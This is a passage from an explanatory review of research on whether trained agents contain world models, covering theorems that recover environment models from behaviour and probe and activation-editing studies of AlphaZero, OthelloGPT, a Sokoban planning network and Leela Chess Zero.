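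A more serious limitation is that the agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its training record and used those estimates to calculate its choices. The algorithm was given only the choices, but there was certainly a model to recover. With 10,000 steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action, an agent tries each combination about 100 times. With that many tries, simple counting would misjudge a probability of 0.2 by about 0.03 on average, which is close to the error in the last row of the table. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model from choices, but it doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model would contain one.

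*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for average failure rates. One part of its error bound shrinks as 1/√n, but another is proportional to the average failure rate and doesn't shrink as the goals get deeper. An agent that gets a tenth of the bets badly wrong could shift the estimate by about a tenth. So long horizons can't make up for frequent failure in this version, and the calculation with δ = 0.9 has no counterpart.

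### Agents that randomise or cannot see the state

Theorem 1 covers only agents that observe the true state and never randomise. Cifuentes (2026) drops both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

A randomising robot could toss a coin to decide which way to turn. It would then always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, whatever the sill was like, and its behaviour would reveal nothing. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below ½, which forces the robot to favour the better side whenever the two sides are far enough apart. The experimenter looks for the value of k at which its preference changes. With N attempts and L = log[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)], the error is at most

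√[2P(1 − P)L/N] + 2L/(3N) + 1/N.

The limit still shrinks as 1/√N, but with larger constants. For 100 attempts at P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.074, compared with 0.048 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

Cifuentes then shows that the same bound holds when the agent can't fully observe the state, even if every state looks the same to it. The robot only has to choose the right side of the bet at the start, and for that it needs to know P. After that, it can move at random, because there is no deadline and it is certain to make its 100 attempts eventually. It doesn't need to know where it is, and it may never find out whether it won. Cifuentes notes that the result depends on stating goals in terms of the true states. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and everything looked alike, an optimal agent would not need to know P. A penalty for slowness might also invalidate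 the result.

Random movement would work just as well for a robot that can see. The only hard part of the goal with 10,001 sub-goals is therefore working out the odds. An agent might manage long projects well and still be very bad at this, in which case it wouldn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof uses only a small subset of the possible goals, and suggest that other kinds of task might also work. Finding everyday tasks that do would make the theorem much easier to apply to real systems.

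The goals in the original proof are also enormous. Written out in full, the bet on 100 attempts lists every possible series of successes and failures, about 10³⁰ of them. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as a run of r successes or a run of s failures. For agents that don't randomise, with δ below ½, the error then shrinks as log n / n, which is faster than 1/√n. However, both alternatives may be almost impossible. At P = 0.3, the probability that 100 attempts all fail is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. Because δ is relative to the best policy, the agent must still pick the better alternative, and nobody could check this by counting its successes.

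For agents with limited observations, Nayebi instead recovers predictions about what the agent will observe. The agent bets on whether a certain observation will follow a sequence of actions that someone else fixed in advance. A yes-or-no bet shows only whether the observation's probability, given the agent's situation, is above or below one half. If the agent chooses between betting on the observation and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, varying that chance reveals the probability itself. This method avoids stating goals in terms of hidden states, but the agent now only makes forecasts and no longer chooses its own actions.

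A model may also cover only part of the environment. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent that can carry out a range of intentions expressed in language must have a partial model, limited to the states and actions relevant to those intentions.

### Changed environments and causal models

A transition function leaves out some facts about cause and effect. Suppose the state of a car includes an engine fault and a warning light, which always appear together. A driver who knows the probability of each combined state after each action can plan for any goal. But if someone tells her the bulb has been disconnected, she also needs to know that the fault causes the light and not the reverse.

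Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, ask what an agent must know to cope with changes in its environment. Their agent makes a single decision that doesn't affect the environment, as when a doctor sorts patients by risk. They tell the agent what has changed, but it can't retrain. Each change is a *local intervention* or a random mixture of local interventions. A local intervention sets a variable to a fixed value or transforms its value without reference to other variables. The model to be recovered consists of a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable given its direct causes.

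Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all such environments, the optimal decisions under all these changes determine the graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the outcome. The proof again relies on the point where a decision switches. Suppose a doctor with no other information must say whether a patient has a disease, and scores a point for being right. The disease has probability 0.3, so she says no. Now suppose a fraction q of patients catch it from a contaminated ward, whatever their condition before. The probability rises to q + 0.3(1 − q), which passes one half when q is 2/7. An experimenter who sees her answer change at 2/7 can calculate the original 0.3. The proof uses many such mixtures to recover the links between variables, including variables the agent never observes.

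If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the recovered model may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also recovered causal models from simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables.

The weak point of the full result is that it requires the agent to make good decisions under every mixture of local interventions on every relevant variable, which is far more than anyone tests in practice. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes will reveal less of the graph. They also expect the result to extend to decisions that affect the environment, but they haven't proved this.

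Richens and colleagues conclude from the driver's case that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one. Neither kind of model is enough to answer every causal question. Nayebi points out that even an exact model of each action's effects doesn't, in general, determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

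### A table in the experimenter's words

To use the algorithm, the experimenter must already have a list of states and actions, since she needs it to write the goals. The algorithm returns a table with one number for each combination of state, action and next state, 2,000 in the experiment. She may not have known some of those numbers, but she supplied the label for every row and column, so the table can't contain a concept that she lacked.

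Even a perfect model of the environment extracted from AlphaZero would contain only the rules of chess, which its programmers supplied, and the opponent's habits if the opponent counts as part of the environment. It would not explain why one legal move is better than another.

The table is also not evidence that the agent plans with a model. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes the information, not that the agent uses it in any particular way. An agent might also have an excellent model but plan so badly that it fails the competence test. The algorithm could then miss knowledge that a probe of the agent's activations would find.

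Researchers have to fit a probe to a particular network, but the same behavioural algorithm applies to any agent and environment that meet its assumptions. The algorithm also works when a company keeps its agent's weights private. Richens and colleagues hope that such methods could help people check the plans of capable agents in environments that people don't understand well, but they acknowledge that this would require more scalable algorithms. The number of rows grows with the square of the number of states, and even a small warehouse has far more than 20 states.

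So far the target has been the true environment. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant that recovers what the agent takes the environment to be like. Suppose the agent has an internal model M, and replace the true probability of success in the definition of δ with the probability calculated from M:

P_M(success under the agent's policy) ≥ (1 − δ) × max P_M(success under any policy).

Here δ measures how far the agent's choices fall short of the best choices as judged by its own model. Theorem 1 then holds unchanged, and the algorithm returns an approximation to M. The route planner with the bricked-up door on its map would fail every goal that depends on using that door, so the original theorem wouldn't apply. The variant would return a table that still includes the door, which could help anyone trying to find out why the robot keeps driving into the wall.

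The variant also helps to explain the experiment, because those agents chose optimally according to the models they had learned, even when the models were wrong. But it assumes what the original theorem was meant to prove, that the agent has a model and acts on it fairly consistently. The agent's success in the world can't establish that assumption. M also still has to use the experimenter's list of states.

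## Reading known concepts from activations and testing whether they are used

Behaviour alone can show how an agent's environment works, but not how the agent makes its choices. Researchers with access to a network's activations can investigate this more directly by fitting probes for concepts that people already understand, then intervening to see whether the network uses them.

### How a probe works

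Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of a chess network encodes mobility, a score for how freely the pieces can move. She collects a large set of positions and calculates the mobility of each, c, with an ordinary program. She runs the network on every position and records the layer's activations, **z**. She then sets some positions aside and uses the rest to find weights **w** and a constant b for which

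g(**z**) = **w** · **z** + b

comes as close as possible to c, usually in the sense of the smallest average squared error. (For a yes-or-no concept, a further function turns the result into a probability.) Finally, she tests the formula on the positions she set aside. This step is essential because a layer with thousands of activations offers so many possible combinations that a formula could fit the first set by luck.

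The usual score for a numerical concept is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the average value of the concept and the sums run over the test positions. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For a layer with only two activations, suppose the fitted formula has **w** = (2, −1) and b = 1, and that there are four test positions.

| Activations | Prediction | True value |
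|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4 | 5 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | 7 | 7 |

The squared errors add up to 2. The true values average 4, and their squared distances from 4 add up to 20, so r² is 1 − 2/20, or 0.9.

### What a score has to beat

We may still learn very little about the network from a score of 0.9, because the concept might be just as easy to read from the raw input. The activations can't contain more information about the position than the input does, but the same information can be harder or easier to read. McGrath and colleagues give the example of an encrypted photograph, which holds as much information as the original although nobody can see what is in it. A layer can only make information easier to read, and we can test whether it has by comparing the score with that of a probe fitted to the raw input.

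Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this comparison into a formula. The *floor* is the score that a chosen set of simple facts about the input already allows, and the *ceiling* is the best score that the whole input allows. The quantity of interest is then

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the floor is 0.8 and the ceiling is 1, a probe that scores 0.9 has covered half the available distance.

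Earlier work had used probes to read the coordinates of places from the language model Llama-2. For places in New York City, the published r² was 0.22 for a small version and 0.36 for a large one. Garg reached 0.33 using only short strings of letters in the places' names, so those scores are not evidence that the model has a map of the city. The evidence was much stronger for the world as a whole, where the probes covered 63–77% of the distance between floor and ceiling.

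When interpreting a probe's score, the ceiling can matter as much as the floor. In a statistical task that Garg designed, a probe's r² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe still covered about four-fifths of the distance from floor to ceiling, so the drop in r² alone does not show that the network had stopped representing the quantity.

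An untrained copy of the network is another useful comparison. Random weights preserve information about the input but mix it into many new combinations, some of which happen to suit a probe, so a probe's score on the trained network means little unless it beats the score on the untrained copy. Researchers can also shuffle the labels among the positions and fit the probe again. If it still does better than chance on new positions, something is wrong with the procedure. McGrath and colleagues used random numbers as a target for much the same purpose.

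### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues fitted probes at each of the 20 layers of AlphaZero's main trunk, in copies of the network saved over a million training steps. Their concepts included the total evaluation score from the chess engine Stockfish 8 and the components of that score, such as material, mobility, king safety, threats and passed pawns. They added 116 concepts of their own, most more specific, such as forks, pins and features of the pawn structure. They fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from a database of human games. The fitting penalised large weights, which pushed most weights to zero.

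Early in training, probes could barely predict Stockfish's total score from the activations. Their r² began to rise after about 16,000 steps, exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards by 64,000 steps, and levelled off at around 128,000. Predictions of many other concepts started to improve at around 32,000 steps, and a second training run gave very similar results. Probes were also good at detecting whether a player could capture the opponent's queen and whether the opponent threatened checkmate. Accuracy on the mate threat rose throughout the network, which suggests that the layers were computing at least one move ahead.

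Each side's piece count was readable from the raw input, so finding it in the activations does not show that AlphaZero learned it. Probes did relatively badly on Stockfish's overall score for threats, though they read some individual threats well. AlphaZero may weigh threats differently from Stockfish, or it may spread the information over more activations than the penalty allowed the probe to use. Many of the worst results involved pawns, and McGrath and colleagues suspect the penalty is a cause here too, because there are usually more pawns than other pieces to track. A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

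Scores for threats and the balance of material peaked in an early layer and then fell sharply. Later layers may have used the information and discarded it, or encoded it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probing only the last layer would have missed this information.

The probe's largest errors are better evidence than a high probe score that the activations contain AlphaZero's own assessment of a position. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them the estimate was much more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a pending capture because Stockfish's search follows exchanges to the end before applying it. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so its network has to take the capture into account. Although the probe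 was fitted to reproduce Stockfish's score, in these positions it followed AlphaZero's assessment instead.

### Why a successful probe doesn't show use

Suppose the heater network from earlier had a third unit that held the room temperature but had no connection to the switch. A probe could read the temperature from that unit perfectly, but changing the unit would never turn the heater on or off.

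A probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies the concept. If players with mobile pieces usually have more space as well, a probe for mobility might really be measuring space. Testing on new positions doesn't reveal the mistake if the two are correlated there too. Researchers could check by changing one concept and keeping the others fixed, but McGrath and colleagues explain why this is difficult in chess. Suppose a queen is under attack and also shields its own king from check. Moving the queen to safety removes one concept from the position but adds another, because the king is now exposed. Researchers could change the activations instead, but this might put the network in a state so unlike anything in training that its output would be meaningless. McGrath and colleagues didn't attempt either kind of intervention, and they describe their results as correlations.

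### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Othello is better suited to such experiments because its rules determine exactly what should change. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour.

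In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to continue lists of Othello moves. It had eight layers of 512 activations each. Its input was only the names of the squares where players had placed discs, such as "E3", with nothing about the rules or the existence of a board. After it was trained on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorisation can't explain this, because another copy, trained only on games that avoided one of the four possible opening moves, made illegal predictions just 0.02% of the time on games it hadn't seen.

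Li and colleagues tested whether the network keeps track of the board by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. It is easy to tell from the list of moves which squares are occupied, but the colour of each disc depends on every capture since it was placed. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small networks with a hidden layer, reduced the error to 1.7%, while their error on the untrained network stayed above 25%. Li and colleagues concluded that the network encoded the board in a nonlinear form.

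Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could classify squares accurately when they were labelled "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the perspective of the player about to move, instead of by disc colour. The best linear probe for black and white was right on 75% of squares, while the best one for "mine" and "theirs" was right on 99.6%.

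The labels matter because the player to move alternates. Suppose one activation is +1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and another is +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black exactly when the two numbers have the same sign. A weighted sum of the two numbers can't express that rule, but a probe with a hidden layer can learn it. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" needs only the first number.

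### Editing the board

Both studies then tested whether the network uses the encoded board to choose its moves. Consider a position with Black to move, in which Black has a disc on E4, White has discs on D4 and D5, and the squares C4, D3 and D6 are empty. Black can play C4, which traps the white disc on D4 against the black one on E4. If D4 were black, C4 would trap nothing in that row. But D6 would become legal, because it would trap D5 against D4. (Assume that no other lines affect these two squares.)

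To make the network treat D4 as black, Nanda and colleagues leave the list of moves unchanged and alter the activations:

**x**′ = **x** + α**w**,

where **x** holds a layer's activations, **w** is the probe's direction for "D4 is mine", and α sets the size of the change. They make the change at every layer while the network computes its next move. Suppose ten moves are legal on the edited board. They take the network's ten most probable moves and count two kinds of error, illegal moves that are among the ten and legal moves that are missing. If the edit has no effect, C4 is wrongly among them and D6 is missing, which makes two errors.

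They did this in 1,000 positions, once to change the owner of a disc and once to remove a disc. The average number of errors per position was as follows.

| Edit | Activations unchanged | Method of Li and colleagues | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Li and colleagues had used a more complicated method that adjusts the activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output matches the desired board. They had also tried it on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, where average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Since these boards could never have appeared in training, the network was applying the rules to them rather than recalling similar games.

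The test could have failed in several ways. If the errors had stayed near 2.7, the probe would have found information that the network didn't use or could get elsewhere. If C4 had disappeared from the predictions but D6 had not appeared, or if moves on the far side of the board had changed too, the edit would have disrupted the network without changing its representation of the board in the intended way. It would also have been a bad sign if a random vector of the same length had produced the same effect as the probe's vector.

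The network sometimes undoes an edit using information from elsewhere. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, they changed a disc at a single layer and the next layer changed it back. Each layer also draws on the activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the true game. Both studies therefore repeat the edit at successive layers. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), who use the same technique in *MetaOthello*, warn that editing every layer may change more than necessary. An edit strong enough to override the network's corrections shows that the encoded board can control the moves, but it is weaker evidence about how much each layer normally relies on that board.

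### How well the Othello result has held up

OthelloGPT probably has more than one way of finding legal moves, and only one of them uses its internal representation of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the accepted picture as two steps, in which the network updates this board and then uses it to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues had already found that picture incomplete. They compared the layer at which the whole board first became readable with the layer at which the correct moves did. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes came first, and this happened more often as the board filled up. Near the end, most empty squares may be legal moves anyway, and cruder rules may be enough to find them. Edits to the internal board still worked in endgames, with an average of 0.11 errors.

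Garg reassessed the probes by comparing them with a formula that uses who placed each disc but ignores all later captures. The formula gets the colour right on 80% of squares. The linear probe for black and white scored only 74% in this comparison, so it is no evidence that the network tracks captures. Probes for "mine" and "theirs" scored 99% against a baseline of 81%, which is about nine-tenths of the possible improvement. This is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but it supports relabelling the discs as "mine" and "theirs", and it uses a stricter control than the original studies did.

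Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, wanted evidence that didn't depend on probes, partly because probes can pick up accidental correlations. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. The activations matched closely, which they consider stronger evidence than probes that the models represent the board. That seems too generous, since all seven models learned from the same games and might resemble each other because of any regularity in the moves. A match between two models also doesn't show that either one uses what they share.

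Chawla and colleagues changed the rules of Othello. In one variant only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour, and in another the trapped discs disappear. They trained single networks on two games at once and fitted separate probes for each game. A probe fitted to one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe could, which is good evidence that the network shares one board between the games. However, a successful edit is weak evidence about the exact direction. For ordinary Othello and the variant with disappearing discs, the two sets of directions worked about equally well, although their average cosine similarity was only about 0.67 (identical directions would score 1).

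Most of these experiments used networks trained on random games, but Li and colleagues also trained one on about 140,000 games between human players. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that Vafa and colleagues later tested such a network and found that it may accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another, even though both sequences lead to the same board. When Vafa and colleagues replaced a small fraction of the network's moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced contained illegal moves. Cao and colleagues infer that a network can still rely on memorised sequences even when the board can be read almost perfectly from its activations.

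However, in Li and colleagues' tests, nonlinear probes of this network got at least 9.4% of the board's squares wrong, and 5% of the network's top predictions were illegal moves. The finding is better evidence that a network can represent the board with partial accuracy and still play unreliably. Cao and colleagues also show that linear probes can separate legal moves from illegal ones, but they leave for future work whether editing the probes' directions changes the network's play.

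### Whether the probe does the work

A sufficiently powerful probe, like the unrestricted function in the robot vacuum cleaner example, could compute the board from the list of moves by itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this worry about the original Othello probes, which were nonlinear. Richens and colleagues make the more general point that, because a researcher fits the probe using labels she has chosen, the model might be in the agent, the probe, or partly in each.

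In the Othello case, the untrained network provides partial evidence against the worry that the probe does the computation itself. There, the same nonlinear probes had the same moves to work with but got a quarter of the squares wrong. The linear result is stronger evidence, since a weighted sum can't keep track of captures. It also shows that the worry was slightly justified, because to report black and white, the nonlinear probe had to do the small step of combining each disc's owner with whose turn it was.

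Editing by adding a vector answers most of the remaining objection. The probe contributes a fixed list of 512 numbers for each square, category and layer, and the network does the rest, including computing that D6 has become legal. But the researcher still supplied the 64 squares and the three categories, just as the experimenter supplied the rows and columns of the transition table.

Not all of these answers apply to AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues used linear probes and compared them with probes trained on the raw input, so the probes can't have done much of the computation themselves. But without interventions, we don't know whether AlphaZero uses most of the concepts they found.

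### Whether the test is circular

Richens and colleagues make a different objection in a footnote. Researchers who edit activations conclude that a network has a world model if its behaviour changes consistently with the edit. Richens and colleagues argue that this risks circular reasoning, because requiring consistent behaviour under interventions already assumes a causal model. They base this on Richens and Everitt's theorem, which shows that an agent must have a causal model if it keeps making good decisions when its environment changes.

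Researchers measured the consistent behaviour in the Othello studies, and they could have found that it was absent. The objection would be decisive if they had taken that behaviour for granted. If behaving consistently implies having a model, then observing consistent behaviour is a reason to believe that a model exists. Richens and colleagues' theorem has a similar structure, because it derives a model from an agent's success at many goals.

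The interventions in Richens and Everitt's theorem change the environment, and the agent is told about the change, whereas those in the Othello experiments change only the network's activations. Even a network with an excellent model would fail the editing test if the researcher had found the wrong direction, so passing is evidence about the chosen direction as well as the network.

The objection does have force in two places, and one is the choice of settings. Researchers choose the size of an edit and the layers it applies to, and Li and colleagues report the starting layer that gave the best result. If researchers try enough settings and keep the one that produces consistent behaviour, some of the consistency comes from that selection. Selection can hardly account for the whole Othello result, where errors fell from 2.7 to about 0.1, but it could matter a great deal where the effect is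 small. Researchers can avoid this problem by fixing the settings first and then testing on new cases.

The other is generalisation, because the experiments changed one disc at a time, in a few thousand positions. No experiment of this size can establish that the network would respond correctly to *any* change in the board, and assuming that it would means assuming most of what the theorem needs. The edits show only that the network encodes the present state of the board and uses it to find legal moves; they do not recover a transition function.

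## Finding plans and search inside trained networks

OthelloGPT only had to predict legal moves, which doesn't require planning. A system that plans has to predict where its actions would lead, and researchers need different evidence to show that a network does this.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets out what evidence would show that an agent plans. It defines planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and acting on the result. If an agent plans in this sense, researchers should be able to find future actions in its activations before it takes them, see it revise bad plans, and change its behaviour by editing the plan.

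The robot with the memorised list of turns would pass two of these tests, because its list contains the turns before it makes them and editing the list changes the route. But the robot never evaluates anything. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, therefore separate plans from search. A plan is just a sequence of future actions. Search means generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the best.

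### Reading a plan from a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless move can make a level unsolvable.

Most of this research examines the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network from *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) by Arthur Guez and colleagues. They trained it by model-free reinforcement learning, with no built-in planning procedure or explicit transition function. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is a sheet of numbers, one for each square of the board. Small grids of weights, called kernels, update each square from its neighbours, using the same weights across the board. The network runs through its layers three times before every move, and each run is called a tick.

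Bush and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Either answer could be "never". A probe that read only the 32 activations at a square did far better than one that read the raw board. Taufeeque and colleagues fitted similar probes on difficult levels, using all three layers at once. Their F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms, were 86.4% for boxes and 72.3% for the agent.

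When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Some ran into an obstacle and were replaced by a detour.

Extra time improved the plans. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which allowed 15 more ticks, the probes predicted its later moves with steadily increasing accuracy. In Taufeeque and colleagues' tests, six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. On levels that the agent solved only with the extra steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

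The agent also paces in circles at the start of some levels, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues think training favoured this because it gives the network time to finish its plan. When they made the network idle for six steps first, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared.

### Making the agent take the longer route

To test whether the plan controls behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one, then counted how often the agent solved the level by the long route. The route was the agent's own in half of the 200-level tests and a box's in the other half. The table gives success rates as percentages, with random vectors of similar length for comparison.

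| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The results for the agent's route are less impressive than they look. Success with random vectors varied so much between the five sets that at least one must have worked on more than 60% of levels at layer 3. With only two routes, almost any disturbance on the short one may be enough to make the agent take the other. The box result at layer 3 is better evidence, because random vectors almost never produced it.

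These were also simple, handmade levels. On standard difficult levels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change single moves with a more precise edit. They succeeded 49.3% of the time with the box probe and only 7.1% with the agent probe. When they counted an attempt as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked, the figures rose to 82.5% and 20.7%. Many of the failed box edits would have left a box obviously stuck. The network seemed to override those edits, which hints that it evaluates moves as well as storing them.

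But a network that only refined its first guess would also improve with more thinking time. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't find a value for each plan in the network's activations, and the thinking time a level needed didn't correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the DRC has a plan but does not explicitly search.

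### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, mostly the same team, traced how the weights produce the plan. They found that probes were unnecessary because individual channels already hold the routes. In a "right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed right. They classified 59 of the 96 channels as path channels.

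Suppose a box stands on square 1 of an open corridor and its target is on square 4. The box has to be pushed right from squares 1, 2 and 3.

1. Kernels that detect boxes and targets put positive numbers in a "right" channel at square 1, where the first push happens, and at square 3, where the last one does.
2. One extension kernel copies activation a square forwards and another copies it a square backwards. Both fill in square 2, and the route is complete.
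3. If a wall blocks the way, the network puts a negative number there. The backward kernel carries it back along the route and erases it, so that a detour can take over. Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets routes turn corners.
4. If two routes leave the box in different directions, their channels suppress each other on the box's square until the stronger one wins.

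Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account directly. When they erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, and to the 37 other channels by 10.5%. In a level with two equally good routes, deleting the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active. Editing the box channels changed the agent's move 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% using the probe. For the agent's own channels, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They suspect that the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlated with the plan.

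The extension kernels contain part of a transition function, since they encode which square a push leads to. How the network evaluates routes is less clear. The agent loses reward with every step, but activations don't get weaker along longer routes. The network usually chooses the shorter route because it reaches the box first, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths.

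They nevertheless compare the path activations to a learned value function and call the network a mesa-optimiser, in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues. The network generates alternatives, discards the ones that fail and selects among the rest, which is stronger evidence of search than the 2024 evidence. Whether it represents an objective explicitly is more debatable, because much of its preference depends on the timing of a race between routes. Their account is also incomplete, since they couldn't interpret 21 of the channels, though they found the same main mechanisms in four other training runs.

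### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

The DRC's architecture suits this kind of planning unusually well because its channels are laid out like the board and it computes in repeated ticks. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, is a harder test because it was built to win at chess. Leela normally uses tree search, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies its policy network alone. This network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights that chooses a move in a single pass. It was trained to predict the results of search, which it might do by looking ahead or by recognising patterns.

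Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version of it didn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If the network looks ahead, the square h4 should matter when it chooses the first move.

They tested this by *activation patching*, which means replacing some activations with those from another input, here the same position changed just enough to alter the best move. Patching the third move's destination square at layer 10 reduced the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the first move's destination and the square they had changed, averaged 0.55.

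The paper also reports an attention head (a component that copies information between squares) that often carries information from the destination of the third move back to that of the first. Setting the single number that controls this link to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe given the first move's destination identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

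The choice of puzzles limits how far this result applies. In 83% of them the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, typically to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% in the original collection. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play, so they didn't test whether the network compares lines, which they would call search.

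Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 puzzles in which the network was split about evenly between two good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network favour the other. We would expect this if the later moves count for or against each line. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the evidence for the seventh was weak.

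### Do pattern rules explain the same results?

Skilled players recognise many tactics at a glance, and a network could learn thousands of rules for doing so. One rule might favour the knight sacrifice whenever a rook can reach the h-file and the king would have no escape. Such a rule would depend on h4, so patching that square would change the network's choice of move even if the network didn't represent the rook's move as a future event.

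Another experiment by Jenner and colleagues makes this explanation harder to defend. Some attention heads connect squares that are a rook's move apart, and others do the same for knights or bishops. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, the researchers blocked information from leaving that move's destination square through the heads for the piece that would land there. They kept the link to the square the piece would move from, so the network could still represent the move but not its consequences. The log-odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A sufficiently detailed rule could include those consequences too, but the network would then need a great many rules.

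Cruz's results support both readings. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found does the same job for the fifth move as for the third, so it isn't tied to one depth. But it responds mainly when the opponent captures on the square just played to, and more strongly when checkmate is near. Another head is more active in positions without a mate. This looks more like a collection of specialised shortcuts than one general procedure. Cruz says the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

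New combinations of familiar steps are a better test, because search should handle them even where memorised patterns often fail. The Sokoban evidence is fairly strong. The DRC trained only on 10-by-10 boards, so it can't have memorised routes for a 40-by-40 level, yet it solved one when Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied its path-extension kernels by 1.4. But in the 2024 experiments it failed on long zigzag corridors once the board reached 16 by 16, no matter how much time it had. Cruz suggests a comparable test for Leela, on chess with slightly different rules, but leaves it to future work.

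The Sokoban circuit also shows that the two readings are partly compatible. Each kernel applies a simple local rule, such as extending a route by one square, and search emerges because the network applies these rules repeatedly and the results compete. Leela can chain its rules together over only 15 layers. There is good evidence that it looks ahead in some sharp tactical positions, but much weaker evidence that it searches in any general way.

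### When the network finds the move and doesn't play it

Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move, even when it works. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations at each of Leela's layers into a move, as if the network had stopped there. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer gave the winning move but the final layer gave a different one. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects.

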